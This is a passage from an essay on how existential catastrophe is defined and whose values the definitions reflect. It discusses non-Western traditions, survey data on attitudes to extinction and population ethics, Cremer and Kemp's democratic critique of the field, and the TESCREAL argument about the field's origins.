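Greaves thinks that even people who do not find extinction enormously bad will probably still need a wider concept of existential catastrophe. Her example is a totalitarian takeover made permanent by technology. If the regime kept everyone in misery and forced them to have children, Benatar would object to every birth, Finneron-Burns could point to billions of victims with good reason to complain, and Lenman could still care how people live despite being indifferent to how long humanity lasts. Pro-extinctionists may fear such a regime more than Bostrom does, since humanity's survival would not console them. They would probably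 reject the surveillance system in the earlier example, which made extinction less likely but dictatorship more likely.

### Ancestors, rebirth and worlds that have already ended

All these positions come from one philosophical tradition, whose writers tend to add up benefits and harms or ask who could complain. Writers in other traditions have sometimes valued different things, and they also disagree with one another.

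Knutsson and Vinding point out that some of the main strands of Buddhist ethics give special priority to reducing suffering, and cite the eighth-century philosopher Shantideva, who argued that we should "dispel the pains of all". This does not imply that he would welcome a quiet end to humanity, because he believed in rebirth, and so would not expect extinction to free anyone from suffering. He also begins his *Bodhicaryavatara* by describing human life as a rare opportunity for spiritual progress, and later hopes to stay in the world as long as there are beings to help. A modern Buddhist who shares his compassion but does not believe in rebirth might reach a very different conclusion about extinction.

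The Confucian philosopher Mencius said that the worst way to fail one's parents is to have no descendants. On this view, people in the quiet ending neglect a duty to their families, even if they all agreed to it. But the Confucian reformer Kang Youwei, in his *Book of Great Unity*, imagined a united world in which public institutions raised children and the family no longer existed. Mencius might regard a future of machine minds without ancestors as a break in the family line, even if Bostrom would count them as humanity. Kang's ideal gives less reason to object to such a future.

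The Kenyan scholar John Mbiti, in *African Religions and Philosophy* (1969), describes the recently dead as "living-dead", who remain part of the community as long as somebody remembers them by name. They lose this place if nobody is left to remember them. Kwasi Wiredu, a Ghanaian philosopher, says in *Philosophy, Humankind and the Environment* that in Akan thought people owe it to their ancestors to leave the land in good condition for posterity. This resembles Kaczmarek and Beard's argument, except that the duty is to care for particular land.

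Mbiti also claimed that traditional African ideas of time include almost no distant future. A definition that depends on what might happen in a billion years would make little sense to people who thought this way. But the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye rejected Mbiti's claim as a generalisation about Africa and argued that Akan thought does include a long future.

Indigenous writers have questioned whether the end of the world is still to come. The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte, in *Indigenous Science (Fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), argues that some Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury argue in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’* (2020) that writers on global catastrophe tend to treat their own world as the only one, although colonisation, slavery and genocide have already ended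 the worlds of many peoples, whose survivors have since imagined futures of their own.

Bostrom's 2002 paper is a good example of what they object to. He mentions that genocide annihilated several Native American nations, but classifies this as a "local" disaster. He also says that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst disasters of the past are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He counts smallpox among these disasters, along with the world wars, though smallpox killed most of the members of some peoples.

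Bostrom could reply that he is measuring how many people a disaster affects, not how much each victim matters, and that human extinction would destroy all peoples at once. That is a fair defence of having a separate word for extinction, but it is less convincing when some people survive. In the earlier example of war and recovery, a nuclear war kills 99% of humanity, and most of the definitions do not count it as an existential catastrophe because the survivors rebuild. If all the survivors came from one country, thousands of languages and ways of life would be gone for good, and whether humanity had "recovered" would depend on whether one surviving culture could make up for the loss of all the others.

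## How many people share the values in the standard definitions?

Cremer and Kemp think few people share the outlook behind the standard definitions, but that outlook combines several values, and many people probably hold some of them without the rest. For example, someone may dread human extinction but see no point in settling other planets, or look forward to digital minds but not care how many there are. Researchers have surveyed philosophers and the public about several of these values separately, and the answers differ considerably between values.

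### Consequentialism among philosophers

Total utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. Its main rivals are deontology, on which some acts are wrong even if they would have the best consequences, and virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do. For *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey in late 2020, and 1,785 completed it. Respondents could endorse more than one theory, so the table gives two figures.

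| Theory | Accept or lean toward it | Accept or lean toward it alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtue ethics | 37% | 25% |
| Deontology | 32% | 20% |
| Consequentialism | 31% | 21% |

No theory has a majority, and consequentialism is about as popular as deontology. Cremer and Kemp cite an older figure of 23.6% for consequentialism and point out that total utilitarians must be rarer still, since many consequentialists are not utilitarians. But as we saw, Bostrom's classes of existential risk do not require total utilitarianism, and even a totalist need not be a consequentialist.

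Another question in the survey was whether you ought to push a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway trolley, killing him but saving five people. 22% of respondents said you ought to push him, and 56% said you ought not to. Someone who thinks you ought not to push him can still think one death is a better outcome than five. In the same way, a deontologist can think a larger happy population is better and deny that we may do whatever it takes to bring it about.

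None of the survey's hundred questions was about population ethics, so it does not measure how many philosophers are totalists. Its reach was also limited, because outside six English-speaking countries Bourget and Chalmers invited only philosophers who publish in English. More than half of the respondents worked in the United States, and about 80% identified with the analytic tradition.

### How bad people find extinction

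Most people think human extinction would be bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of 185 Americans in 2022, 143 people in China in 2023 and another 251 Americans in 2024. In each group, between 66% and 70% said it would be bad if humanity went extinct within about a century. Between 7% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. These were small online samples, and the researchers excluded more than a quarter of the Chinese participants for failing an attention check.

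This does not show whether people find extinction bad because of the deaths or the lost future. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans for reasons, the ones they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die. The first two go beyond the harm to the victims, but neither implies that the future should contain as many people as possible.

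Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's comparison directly. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. People who put these in the expected order then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. Anyone who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad". (Parfit's version had 99% dying, but the researchers wanted recovery to seem more plausible.)

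Different participants saw different versions of the question. In one, the catastrophes killed zebras instead of people, and in another they made people sterile without killing anyone. A third version reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after a catastrophe. The last described a future "better than today in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or sadness. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

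| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The figures show that people's answers depend heavily on what they have in mind, so a critic could cite the first row as evidence that the public rejects Parfit's view, and a defender could cite the last row as evidence that it accepts it. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a Future of Life Institute article about the study, says that people's views on how bad extinction would be "may be relatively unstable", partly because most people have not thought much about it before.

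Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they reflected more. They found that participants who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But people who do well on this test may differ from others in many ways, so the finding does not show that reflection would change anyone's mind.

Participants who read the version with the very good future were also told that humanity was guaranteed to recover if 80% of people died, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. We cannot tell how much each of these three changes contributed to the result. The description of the future also does not mention advanced technology, space settlement or a large population. A participant could have imagined something like the contented society on Earth and still have answered that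 losing it would be uniquely bad. The 77% therefore does not support the idea that humanity has to reach technological maturity.

The percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the three outcomes in another order. In the British group that saw the plain question, 44 of 257 people did so, and the 50 who found extinction uniquely bad were only 19% of the whole group. Those 44 might have included someone who agreed with Benatar that extinction is better than continuing. About a third of the Oxford students who saw the plain question gave another ranking, compared with 15% of those who read about the very good future. Some of them may have misread the question, but others may have doubted that extinction was the worst outcome.

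The last column is the study's best evidence that people who work on existential risk, or care most about it, differ from the public, but it is not very strong. Schubert and colleagues recruited these participants through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, so many may have been supporters rather than researchers. Only 28 answered the plain version of the second question.

### How much priority people give it

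The priority people give to reducing the risk of extinction depends just as much on how the question is asked. In the 2022 American sample, 63% agreed that it should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". But when the 2024 sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Only transport and car crashes ranked lower.

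Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve the highest priority. The median American answer was 30%, although the median estimate of the actual chance was 5%. In China the figures were 40% and 15%. Bostrom's arithmetic implies that a far smaller risk would deserve that priority.

The researchers then tried to persuade people to give extinction a higher priority. They asked half of a group of 1,000 Americans to think first about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. That half's median threshold for making extinction the top priority was a 9.5% chance of it happening, compared with 20% in the other half. But both halves gave extinction about the same priority relative to issues such as healthcare and education. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome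 by its value. This did not raise the priority they gave to extinction either.

The untrained groups in these two experiments disagreed. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour a current issue) to +3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risk), one averaged 0.54 and the other −0.68. The group that averaged 0.54 had just imagined a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, which may explain the difference.

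Most people do not seem to set their priorities by Bostrom's calculation, even when taught the method. They may distrust the numbers, or feel that they owe more to people who are ill or poor today, so this does not show that they think future people are worthless. Coleman and colleagues say they did not carefully measure how much extra weight people give to those alive today.

Another study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), tested messages about the dangers of artificial intelligence on 1,063 people. It found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. This is weak evidence about values, because a father can believe that human extinction would be the worst thing that could happen and still be more likely to sign a petition about his daughter's phone than one about extinction.

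### Do people want more happy lives?

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked Americans online about several questions that divide totalists from their opponents. In one study, 157 people imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, and rated how adding one more person would change it, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.1 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.1 for adding an extremely unhappy one. In a later study with 369 people, participants again thought that adding a happy person made the world better, whether it started empty or with 10 billion people.

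On average, then, these participants did not share Narveson's view that we should be neutral about making happy people. But a totalist needs more than that. Caviola and colleagues also asked 789 people to compare civilisations that would last for millions of years, with plenty of planets and no overcrowding. Participants who read that everyone in them would be equally happy gave these average answers, where 7 is a strong preference for the larger civilisation and 4 is no preference:

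| Choice | Average answer |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 people or 10,000 | 5.1 |
| 1 million people or 10 million | 4.3 |
| 1 billion people or 10 billion | 3.7 |

For a totalist, the larger civilisation is ten times as valuable in every row. These participants preferred the larger civilisation when the populations were small, but slightly preferred a billion people to 10 billion. Their median answer for the ideal population of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million.

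They were not averagists either, since an averagist would have no preference in any row. In other experiments, Caviola and colleagues found that people cared about both the total and the average, and gave more weight to the total when prompted to reflect. People also wanted more happiness than suffering. Even when happiness and suffering were equally intense, participants on average thought about 62% of people had to be happy for a world to be worth having, though the most common answer was 51%.

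Reinstein's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical* summarises two expert reviews of this work. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, has only weak confidence in the main result about adding people, because he expects the answers to depend on which other populations people could choose. He also thinks the 62% might come from the wording. If the researchers had asked how many *unhappy* people would make a world bad overall, participants might also have required a clear majority.

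The other reviewer, who is anonymous, doubts that the answers measure moral views. In one experiment, fewer than half of the participants could tell that two populations contained the same total happiness. The reviewer also objects to the phrase "people believe", because an average of very different moral views may be a view that nobody holds. This objection is a fair criticism of the 3.7 in the table, since the answers behind it ranged widely.

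A reader of *The psychology of population ethics*, an online post about the research, raised a simpler problem. People who say a new happy person makes the world better may be thinking of her parents and friends. They could then still agree with Narveson, because they would be valuing her effect on others rather than her existence itself.

### Enhancement and digital minds

About 1,100 of the philosophers in the 2020 survey also saw questions on subjects that interest transhumanists:

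| Question | More favourable answer | Less favourable answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is human genetic engineering permissible? | Yes: 64% | No: 19% |
| Would you choose immortality? | Yes: 45% | No: 41% |
| If a digital copy replaced your brain, would you survive? | Yes: 28% | No: 54% |
| Will some future AI systems be conscious? | Yes: 39% | No: 27% |

Transhumanism does not seem to be a fringe position among these philosophers, at least if it means only that some changes to human nature are acceptable. But "genetic engineering" could mean curing a disease before birth, which Sandel accepts, as well as designing a more intelligent child, which he opposes. The immortality question is about what people would choose for themselves, and they might want others to be free to choose differently.

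The answers about digital copies matter more for Bostrom's largest estimates, which assume that future minds run mainly on computers. Most respondents thought that uploading would kill the person, but that does not settle whether the copy's life would be worth having. Someone who would never upload herself could still welcome a new digital person, as she might welcome a child.

We can't infer from any of these answers how many philosophers think humanity must reach technological maturity. A philosopher can think genetic engineering is permissible, hope to live for a thousand years, and still not consider it a catastrophe if a society decides it has enough technology.

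There is much less evidence about the public. Cremer and Kemp say it is unknown how many people would accept the premises of transhumanism if asked. They cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were male and the median age was in the early thirties. The survey covered members of one organisation nearly twenty years ago, so it doesn't show how many people sympathise with its aims.

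### Who studies existential risk

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, made the first systematic count of publications on global catastrophic and existential risk. They found 3,437 documents and sorted them into ten clusters corresponding to major risks. Authors were concentrated in the United States and Britain and imbalanced by gender, and a few were very prolific. Luke Kemp is one of the study's authors, so it is not wholly independent of the critics, though other researchers can check its count.

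We cannot infer what the authors value from such a count. An engineer who studies how to grow food after a nuclear war appears in the same literature as Bostrom, but may have no opinion on posthumans.

Cremer and Kemp describe a field located mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, with hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropic funding. They say much of the money comes from millionaires and billionaires, some of whom also hold advisory positions. Part of this description is out of date because two of the main Oxford institutes have closed.

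### Three meanings of "minority"

Critics who say that the standard definitions express the values of a minority may mean that few people hold those values. Probably few people do hold all of them, but the same is true of many other moral views. Virtue ethics is a minority view among philosophers, and a much smaller minority of the public seems to believe that extinction would be good.

Cremer and Kemp may instead mean that a small group has a lot of influence. They count 1,046 citations of Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers and mention that a UN Secretary-General's report refers to existential risk. But a small, powerful group can still have popular opinions. Very few people set interest rates, yet most of the public agrees with them that prices should not double every year. To show that researchers impose unusual values on everyone else, we therefore need evidence about the researchers' values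 as well as their power.

Of the philosophers who completed the 2020 survey, 357 were women and 1,365 were men. Only 9 listed African or Africana philosophy as a specialism, and 37 listed Asian philosophy. Bourget and Chalmers included no questions from non-Western traditions because they found none that enough respondents would know and that would work as multiple choice, though they admit they could have done more. We can therefore learn very little from their results about how many philosophers would agree with Mencius or Wiredu on what we owe our ancestors.

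But we cannot infer people's values from their backgrounds. A philosopher in Nairobi may be a total utilitarian, and a professor at Oxford may think that humanity should stay on Earth and look after it. If more women and more people from Africa and Asia worked in existential risk studies, the field would look more like the world's population, but we would still have to ask the new researchers what sort of future they wanted.

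## Do contested values make the field illegitimate?

Suppose most people who work on existential risk turned out to be transhumanists and total utilitarians. Some people would conclude that the field is illegitimate. They might mean that researchers' values distort their findings, for example by leading them to exaggerate a danger. Or they might mean that a small group is making choices for people who never had a say. This second objection can hold even if the findings are accurate. An engineer who correctly estimates that a dam has a 1% chance of bursting is not thereby entitled to move the villagers below it by force.

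### Cremer and Kemp's argument

Cremer and Kemp released the first version of their argument in December 2021. Cremer was then at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the criticism came from inside the field. Their revised chapter appeared in September 2024. Both versions make roughly this argument:

1. The field's founding outlook, the techno-utopian approach, defines existential risk by transhumanist, total utilitarian and strong longtermist values.
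2. Few people hold these values.
3. The field speaks about humanity as a whole, and it advises governments.
4. A small group should not decide for everyone else which futures to protect and which dangers to accept.
5. The field's judgements on these matters therefore lack democratic standing.
6. People could also use the same values to justify dangerous measures, so the field might increase the risks it studies.

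Cremer and Kemp call the growing academic attention to human extinction "commendable and overdue" and do not conclude that researchers should stop. They accept that an unpopular moral view may be correct, but they worry that the field relies on one unpopular view when nobody knows which view is right.

### How far does the founding outlook extend?

Cremer and Kemp describe the techno-utopian approach as an "ideal type", a simplified model that real cases fit only roughly. They compare it to capitalism, a label that applies to both Sweden and the United States although their economies differ a good deal. Similarly, a group of books can share an outlook even if no author accepts all of it.

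This is a reasonable way to describe a pattern, but it doesn't show what a particular researcher believes or what a particular definition requires. Premise 1 is most accurate about Bostrom's classes, which depend on technological maturity. It is less accurate about Ord's wording, which doesn't specify what humanity's potential is, and it is false of definitions that mention only extinction. A scientist who estimates how likely a virus is to kill everyone can therefore accept the whole argument and continue her work.

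To show that the founding outlook still dominates, Cremer and Kemp compare the 1,046 citations of two papers by Bostrom with the 24 of a 2018 paper by Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas. The 2018 paper proposes studying what could harm humanity, why we are vulnerable to it and how we are exposed to it. Cremer and Kemp admit that the comparison is imperfect. They counted in May 2021, when the newer paper was only about three years old. Dividing by the years each paper had been available gives about 39 citations a year for each of Bostrom's papers and about 8 for the newer one, which reduces Bostrom's lead from roughly forty times to roughly five. Researchers also cite papers they disagree with, as Cremer and Kemp do themselves.

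Premise 2 is hard to assess as a whole because public support varies so much between values and with the wording of the question. Defenders of the field also reply that many of its conclusions do not require unusual values.

Someone might want 8 billion ordinary people to live on Earth at any one time for the next 100,000 years. If each lives for 80 years, that is 10 trillion lives. If she thinks a future life matters only 1% as much as a present one, the future lives still matter as much as 100 billion present ones, more than twelve times the number of people now alive. She has good reason to make preventing extinction a high priority, even though she has no interest in posthumans or other planets.

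Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories give us reasons to worry about extinction, but they deny that those theories also support strong longtermism or have the same practical implications. This woman illustrates their point too, since she would be delighted by a society that lived happily on Earth and never reached technological maturity. The reply therefore defends research on extinction much better than it defends the rest of Bostrom's classification.

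### Does the field need democratic approval?

Some evidence suggests that the field has political influence. Cremer and Kemp report that Boris Johnson referred to Ord while prime minister, and that a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has passed advice from well-known researchers to the British government. One of its reports repeated recommendations about artificial intelligence from Ord's book.

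The political theorist Hélène Landemore defines an elite as a group that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce and that has the power to make decisions. Existential risk researchers clearly meet the first condition. It is less clear that they have the power to make decisions, because a minister can ignore their advice. But advice can have a large effect before anyone votes, especially if ministers hear from only one group of experts and never learn about the alternatives.

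Other experts are unrepresentative too. The scientists who write for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) are much better educated than the average person and probably more worried about the climate. However, governments set up the panel, and their delegates approve the summaries for policymakers line by line, so its authority does not depend on the scientists being typical. The American law on catastrophic risk has similar standing, at least within the United States, because elected legislators chose its definition, which mentions only extinction.

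Premise 4 is also more convincing when applied to decisions than to research or persuasion. In the mid-eighteenth century, very few people in Britain wanted to abolish the slave trade. The campaigners were right despite having no mandate, but they still had to persuade Parliament before the law changed. Similarly, a transhumanist may argue in public that a future without posthumans would be a catastrophe. It would be quite different if she persuaded a government to act on this view while telling voters only that she wanted to prevent human extinction.

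Another difficulty is that most of the people affected cannot vote, because they do not exist yet. Suppose everyone now alive votes for a cheap source of energy whose waste will poison the water supply in 300 years. The vote may be democratic among the living, but the people who will have to drink the water have good reason to complain. A longtermist could say that researchers who speak up for them correct a fault in democracy. That is a good argument for letting researchers speak, but not for letting them decide alone what future people would want, since those people might care more about clean rivers than space travel.

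Cremer and Kemp also think that democracy leads to better judgements. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page suggesting that a diverse group can solve problems more accurately than a less diverse group of better individual problem-solvers. Landemore uses this work to argue that inclusive democracies will tend to make better choices than a wise few.

A simpler model shows what arguments of this kind depend on. Suppose 101 people vote independently on a factual question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. So adding people helps if they tend to be right and do not all make the same mistakes. On unfamiliar questions, such as whether a new technology could kill everyone, we may not know whether these conditions hold.

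The model also assumes that there is a right answer. A vote on whether humanity should settle other planets may reveal what people want, even if the question has no right answer. Cremer and Kemp's appeal to fairness is therefore a better argument than their appeal to accuracy when the disagreement is about values.

### Could the values justify dangerous measures?

In FARSIGHT's *Treacherous Utopia*, Torres gives the most alarming version of premise 6. The article cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in *Time* that states should be willing to attack data centres to stop dangerous AI development, even at some risk of nuclear war. Torres explains that, on this reasoning, a nuclear war might kill 5 billion people but would leave 3 billion to carry on civilisation, whereas AI would kill everyone.

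This reasoning does not always require longtermism. Suppose an attack would cut the chance that AI kills everyone by 50 percentage points, but would also create a 50% chance of the war. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the attack prevents 4 billion deaths in expectation and causes 2.5 billion, so someone who gives no weight to future people could support it.

Now suppose the attack would cut the risk from AI by only 0.1 percentage points. It would save 8 million living people in expectation but still lead to 2.5 billion deaths, so she would oppose it. But if we also count Sagan's 500 trillion future people, it would save about 500 billion lives in expectation. A totalist who expects the survivors of the war to recover might conclude that the attack is worthwhile.

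Torres is therefore right that these values can make a great difference, but they matter most when the danger is small. When people think the danger is large, their estimate of the risk may justify extreme measures even without unusual values. In that case, questioning the estimate is more useful than questioning their view of future people.

Sandberg, whom FARSIGHT also interviewed, says he has "never encountered any longtermist who condones violence". He adds that people in the movement constantly debate extremism and the paradoxes of nearly infinite values. He points out that religion has led to wars and the search for social justice to the Gulags, but that nobody thinks this is a reason to give up on justice.

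This is a fair reply to the claim that longtermists are violent people, but it does not fully answer the worry about what someone else could do with their arguments. Cremer and Kemp say they do not accuse most believers of wanting to justify terrible acts, and point out that Marx did not intend communism to justify dictatorship either. A sensible response is to put firm limits on what anyone may do for a good cause. Riedener's Thomist already has such limits, because she may not kill an innocent scientist to make extinction less likely. A total utilitarian has to add them, or explain why breaking them would do more harm than good.

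#### Surveillance and emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp especially criticise Bostrom's suggestion that surveillance might protect us from an easily made weapon that could devastate civilisation. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officials could send police or drones when someone did something suspicious.

Defenders reply that Bostrom discusses what might be necessary *if* such a weapon is possible, and that he also describes how a tyrant could abuse the system. Cremer and Kemp answer that his paper includes a box of policy implications. In a later article for the public, Bostrom told readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes might be the only way to stabilise civilisation. His recommendation is conditional, but a politician who wants more surveillance may quote it without the condition.

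Almost everyone, transhumanist or not, would want to stop a weapon that let any angry person destroy a city. They would disagree about how likely such a weapon is, whether surveillance would work and how much freedom they would give up for it.

There are good historical reasons to worry that governments will use the fear of a catastrophe to take more power than they need. Cremer and Kemp mention the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and which allowed the indefinite detention of migrants without criminal prosecution. They also argue that the threat of sudden nuclear war led the country to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons.

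They cite a study of natural disasters as evidence that emergency powers can make a crisis worse. More people died where governments had more of these powers, even after the researchers allowed for the size and severity of the disaster. This is suggestive, but countries with strong emergency powers may differ in other ways, such as weaker courts or a less free press. We also can't tell from the study what would happen in a catastrophe that threatened everyone.

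Cremer and Kemp think that ordinary citizens would stop the most extreme measures, since voters do not want to die in a catastrophe. They report that the public has little desire to use nuclear weapons. But people may be less cautious when the victims live elsewhere. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, most Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. A vote that included the Iranians would presumably have gone differently. Democracy is a better safeguard if everyone at risk can take part, but no institution gives everyone in the world a vote.

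#### Stopping dangerous technologies

The values more directly affect how we treat technology. Cremer and Kemp cite a best guess that natural hazards have at most a 0.05% chance of wiping out humanity in a century. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes at one in six, more than 300 times as high. The two figures measure different things, but most of the gap comes from dangers that people create. Cremer and Kemp ask why researchers so rarely study how to stop the technologies responsible.

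Someone who would be happy with the contented society can treat a permanent ban on a dangerous technology as one option among others. A transhumanist has to count what humanity would lose, and if the ban kept humanity from ever reaching technological maturity, it would itself be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's classification. Premise 6 is most plausible here, because the definition makes one of the safer options look disastrous.

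Many researchers would say they ignore the option of a ban because they think governments could not enforce it, not because they want the technology. Cremer and Kemp cite weather modification as a counterexample. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty then banned the use of such techniques in war. The treaty seems to have discouraged further research. Weather modification was never a very useful weapon, so this case doesn't show that governments could stop a technology that promised enormous profits. But governments can sometimes agree to give up a technology, and researchers should not assume that a ban would fail before they have looked into it.

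### Values in other sciences

Researchers in many fields have to use definitions that depend on values. Baruch Fischhoff, Stephen Watson and Chris Hope argued in *Defining Risk* (1984) that choosing a definition of risk is political, because it can affect which technologies look safe and who gets money and power.

Suppose a coal mine has 1,000 miners, produces a million tonnes a year and has 5 deaths. The owner then buys machines. The mine now has 300 miners, produces the same amount and has 3 deaths. Deaths per million tonnes have fallen from 5 to 3, so the owner says the mine is safer. Deaths per thousand miners have risen from 5 to 10, so the union says it is more dangerous. Both have counted correctly. To choose between the two measures, we have to decide whether we care more about how many people die to produce the coal or how much danger each miner faces.

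The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls scientific claims of this type "mixed", because they are about facts but contain a term that depends on a value judgement. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is an example. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), she argues that research on mixed claims can be objective if scientists make their value assumptions explicit, check whether people disagree about them, and consult those affected if there is disagreement.

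The claim that an engineered virus could cause an existential catastrophe passes this test quite easily, since almost everyone opposes the deaths it would involve. The claim that a peaceful society on Earth would be an existential catastrophe does badly. Bostrom states the assumptions behind it, and we know that people disagree about them, but nobody has asked the people who might prefer to live in that society. By Alexandrova's standard, parts of the field can be objective even if other parts don't yet meet it.

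#### Health and poverty

Psychiatry shows how a field can survive a bad value judgement. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. Gay activists and some psychiatrists argued that this reflected prejudice, since many gay people lived well and suffered mainly from how others treated them. The association's board removed the entry, and in 1974 its members voted to uphold the decision, with 58% in favour.

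The old entry did great harm, and the people it harmed had little say in it. But removing it did not require anyone to give up the concept of mental illness or stop treating depression. Similarly, if critics are right about permanent stagnation, researchers could drop it from the definition of existential risk and go on studying pandemics.

Poverty is another useful comparison. The World Bank uses a fixed line for extreme poverty, while the European Union counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of their country's median. If everyone's income doubles, the number of people below the fixed line falls, but the number below the relative line stays the same. Economists disagree about which line matters more, but they can publish both figures, and readers can use the one that suits their purpose, whether they care mainly about hunger or inequality.

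#### Whose values should researchers use?

If scientists cannot avoid value judgements, they might use the public's values rather than their own. The philosopher Andrew Schroeder defends this approach in *Democratic Values* (2021) because he thinks it gives people with different values a better reason to trust scientists. For example, a conservative farmer may accept a left-wing chemist's report on pesticides if he knows that her politics did not affect which harms she counted.

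One problem with this approach is that the public may hold cruel values. Most people in 1950 would probably have agreed that homosexuality was a disorder. Another problem, for existential risk, is that people's answers change so much with the wording of the question. In the British survey, the share who found extinction uniquely bad ranged from 23% to 77%. A researcher who wanted to use the public's values would first have to decide which of these answers expressed them.

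She could still present results that most people would find relevant, such as the chance that everyone dies, and report results based on her own values separately. That would address much of Schroeder's concern about trust.

### What is different about existential risk?

Psychiatrists can correct their mistakes partly because patients can complain. After human extinction nobody would be left to complain, and people under a permanent dictatorship might never get the chance. This makes it important to choose the right definition of existential risk, but it does not settle whether that definition should be broad or narrow. Governments using too narrow a definition may ignore a danger that turns out to be permanent, while those using too broad a one may create a permanent world authority to prevent something most people would have been happy to live with.

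The size of the stakes also affects how people argue. A poverty researcher who overestimates a problem by 20% may waste some money. Someone who thinks 10³² lives are at stake can make almost any other concern look trivial, so a small error in her values can have a huge effect on her advice.

A small number of donors have also had an unusual amount of influence. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna founded Open Philanthropy, a funding organisation now called Coefficient Giving. When Cremer and Kemp searched its records in December 2021, they found that it had given $196 million to work on risks from AI, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks. Not all of this money went to work on existential risk, and the figures are now old.

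Large donations do not show that the research is wrong. Private donors also fund much medical research. But when a drug company pays for a trial, doctors expect the researchers to disclose it, and they trust the result more if someone with no link to the company reproduces it. It is reasonable to ask for the same disclosure and independent checks in existential risk studies. If most of the money comes from people who share an outlook, researchers may also avoid questions their funders would dislike, even if nobody tells them to.

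These differences give the field a stronger reason than most to be open about its values and to involve other people, but they do not make its concepts uniquely subjective. We could say much the same about nuclear strategy, where a few experts with government money have long worked on decisions that could kill hundreds of millions of people.

### Does it matter where the concept came from?

Some critics object to the concept's origins as well as its content. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres argue that seven overlapping ideologies lie behind the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can do. "TESCREAL" stands for:

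- **Transhumanism**
- **Extropianism**, a libertarian form of transhumanism from the 1980s and 1990s
- **Singularitarianism**, the expectation that machines will soon surpass us and transform the world
- **Cosmism**, a vision of humanity merging with technology and spreading through space
- **Rationalism**, an online movement that tries to improve reasoning and that grew up around Yudkowsky
- **Effective altruism**
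- **Longtermism**

Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human race by controlling who has children. There is a historical link through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2002 paper includes "dysgenic" pressures, which shows that some of the old concerns also reached the literature on existential risk.

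Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, a working paper from the University of Antwerp, argues that effective altruism is a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". By the late 1990s, transhumanists had a reputation for extreme politics and reckless optimism. In a 2002 strategy document, the transhumanist James Hughes advised them to emphasise safety and fairness and to accept a role for government. According to Gleiberman, transhumanists then presented their goals as a way of saving lives, some by stressing the benefits of curing ageing and others, including Bostrom, by stressing the risk of losing the future.

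Gleiberman points to plans that early transhumanists shared with later longtermists, such as settling space, building superintelligent AI and creating digital minds. These shared plans support the claim that some influential people kept their goals when they changed their arguments. They are much weaker evidence about the thousands who joined effective altruism to fight malaria, or about disaster researchers who had never heard of the Extropians.

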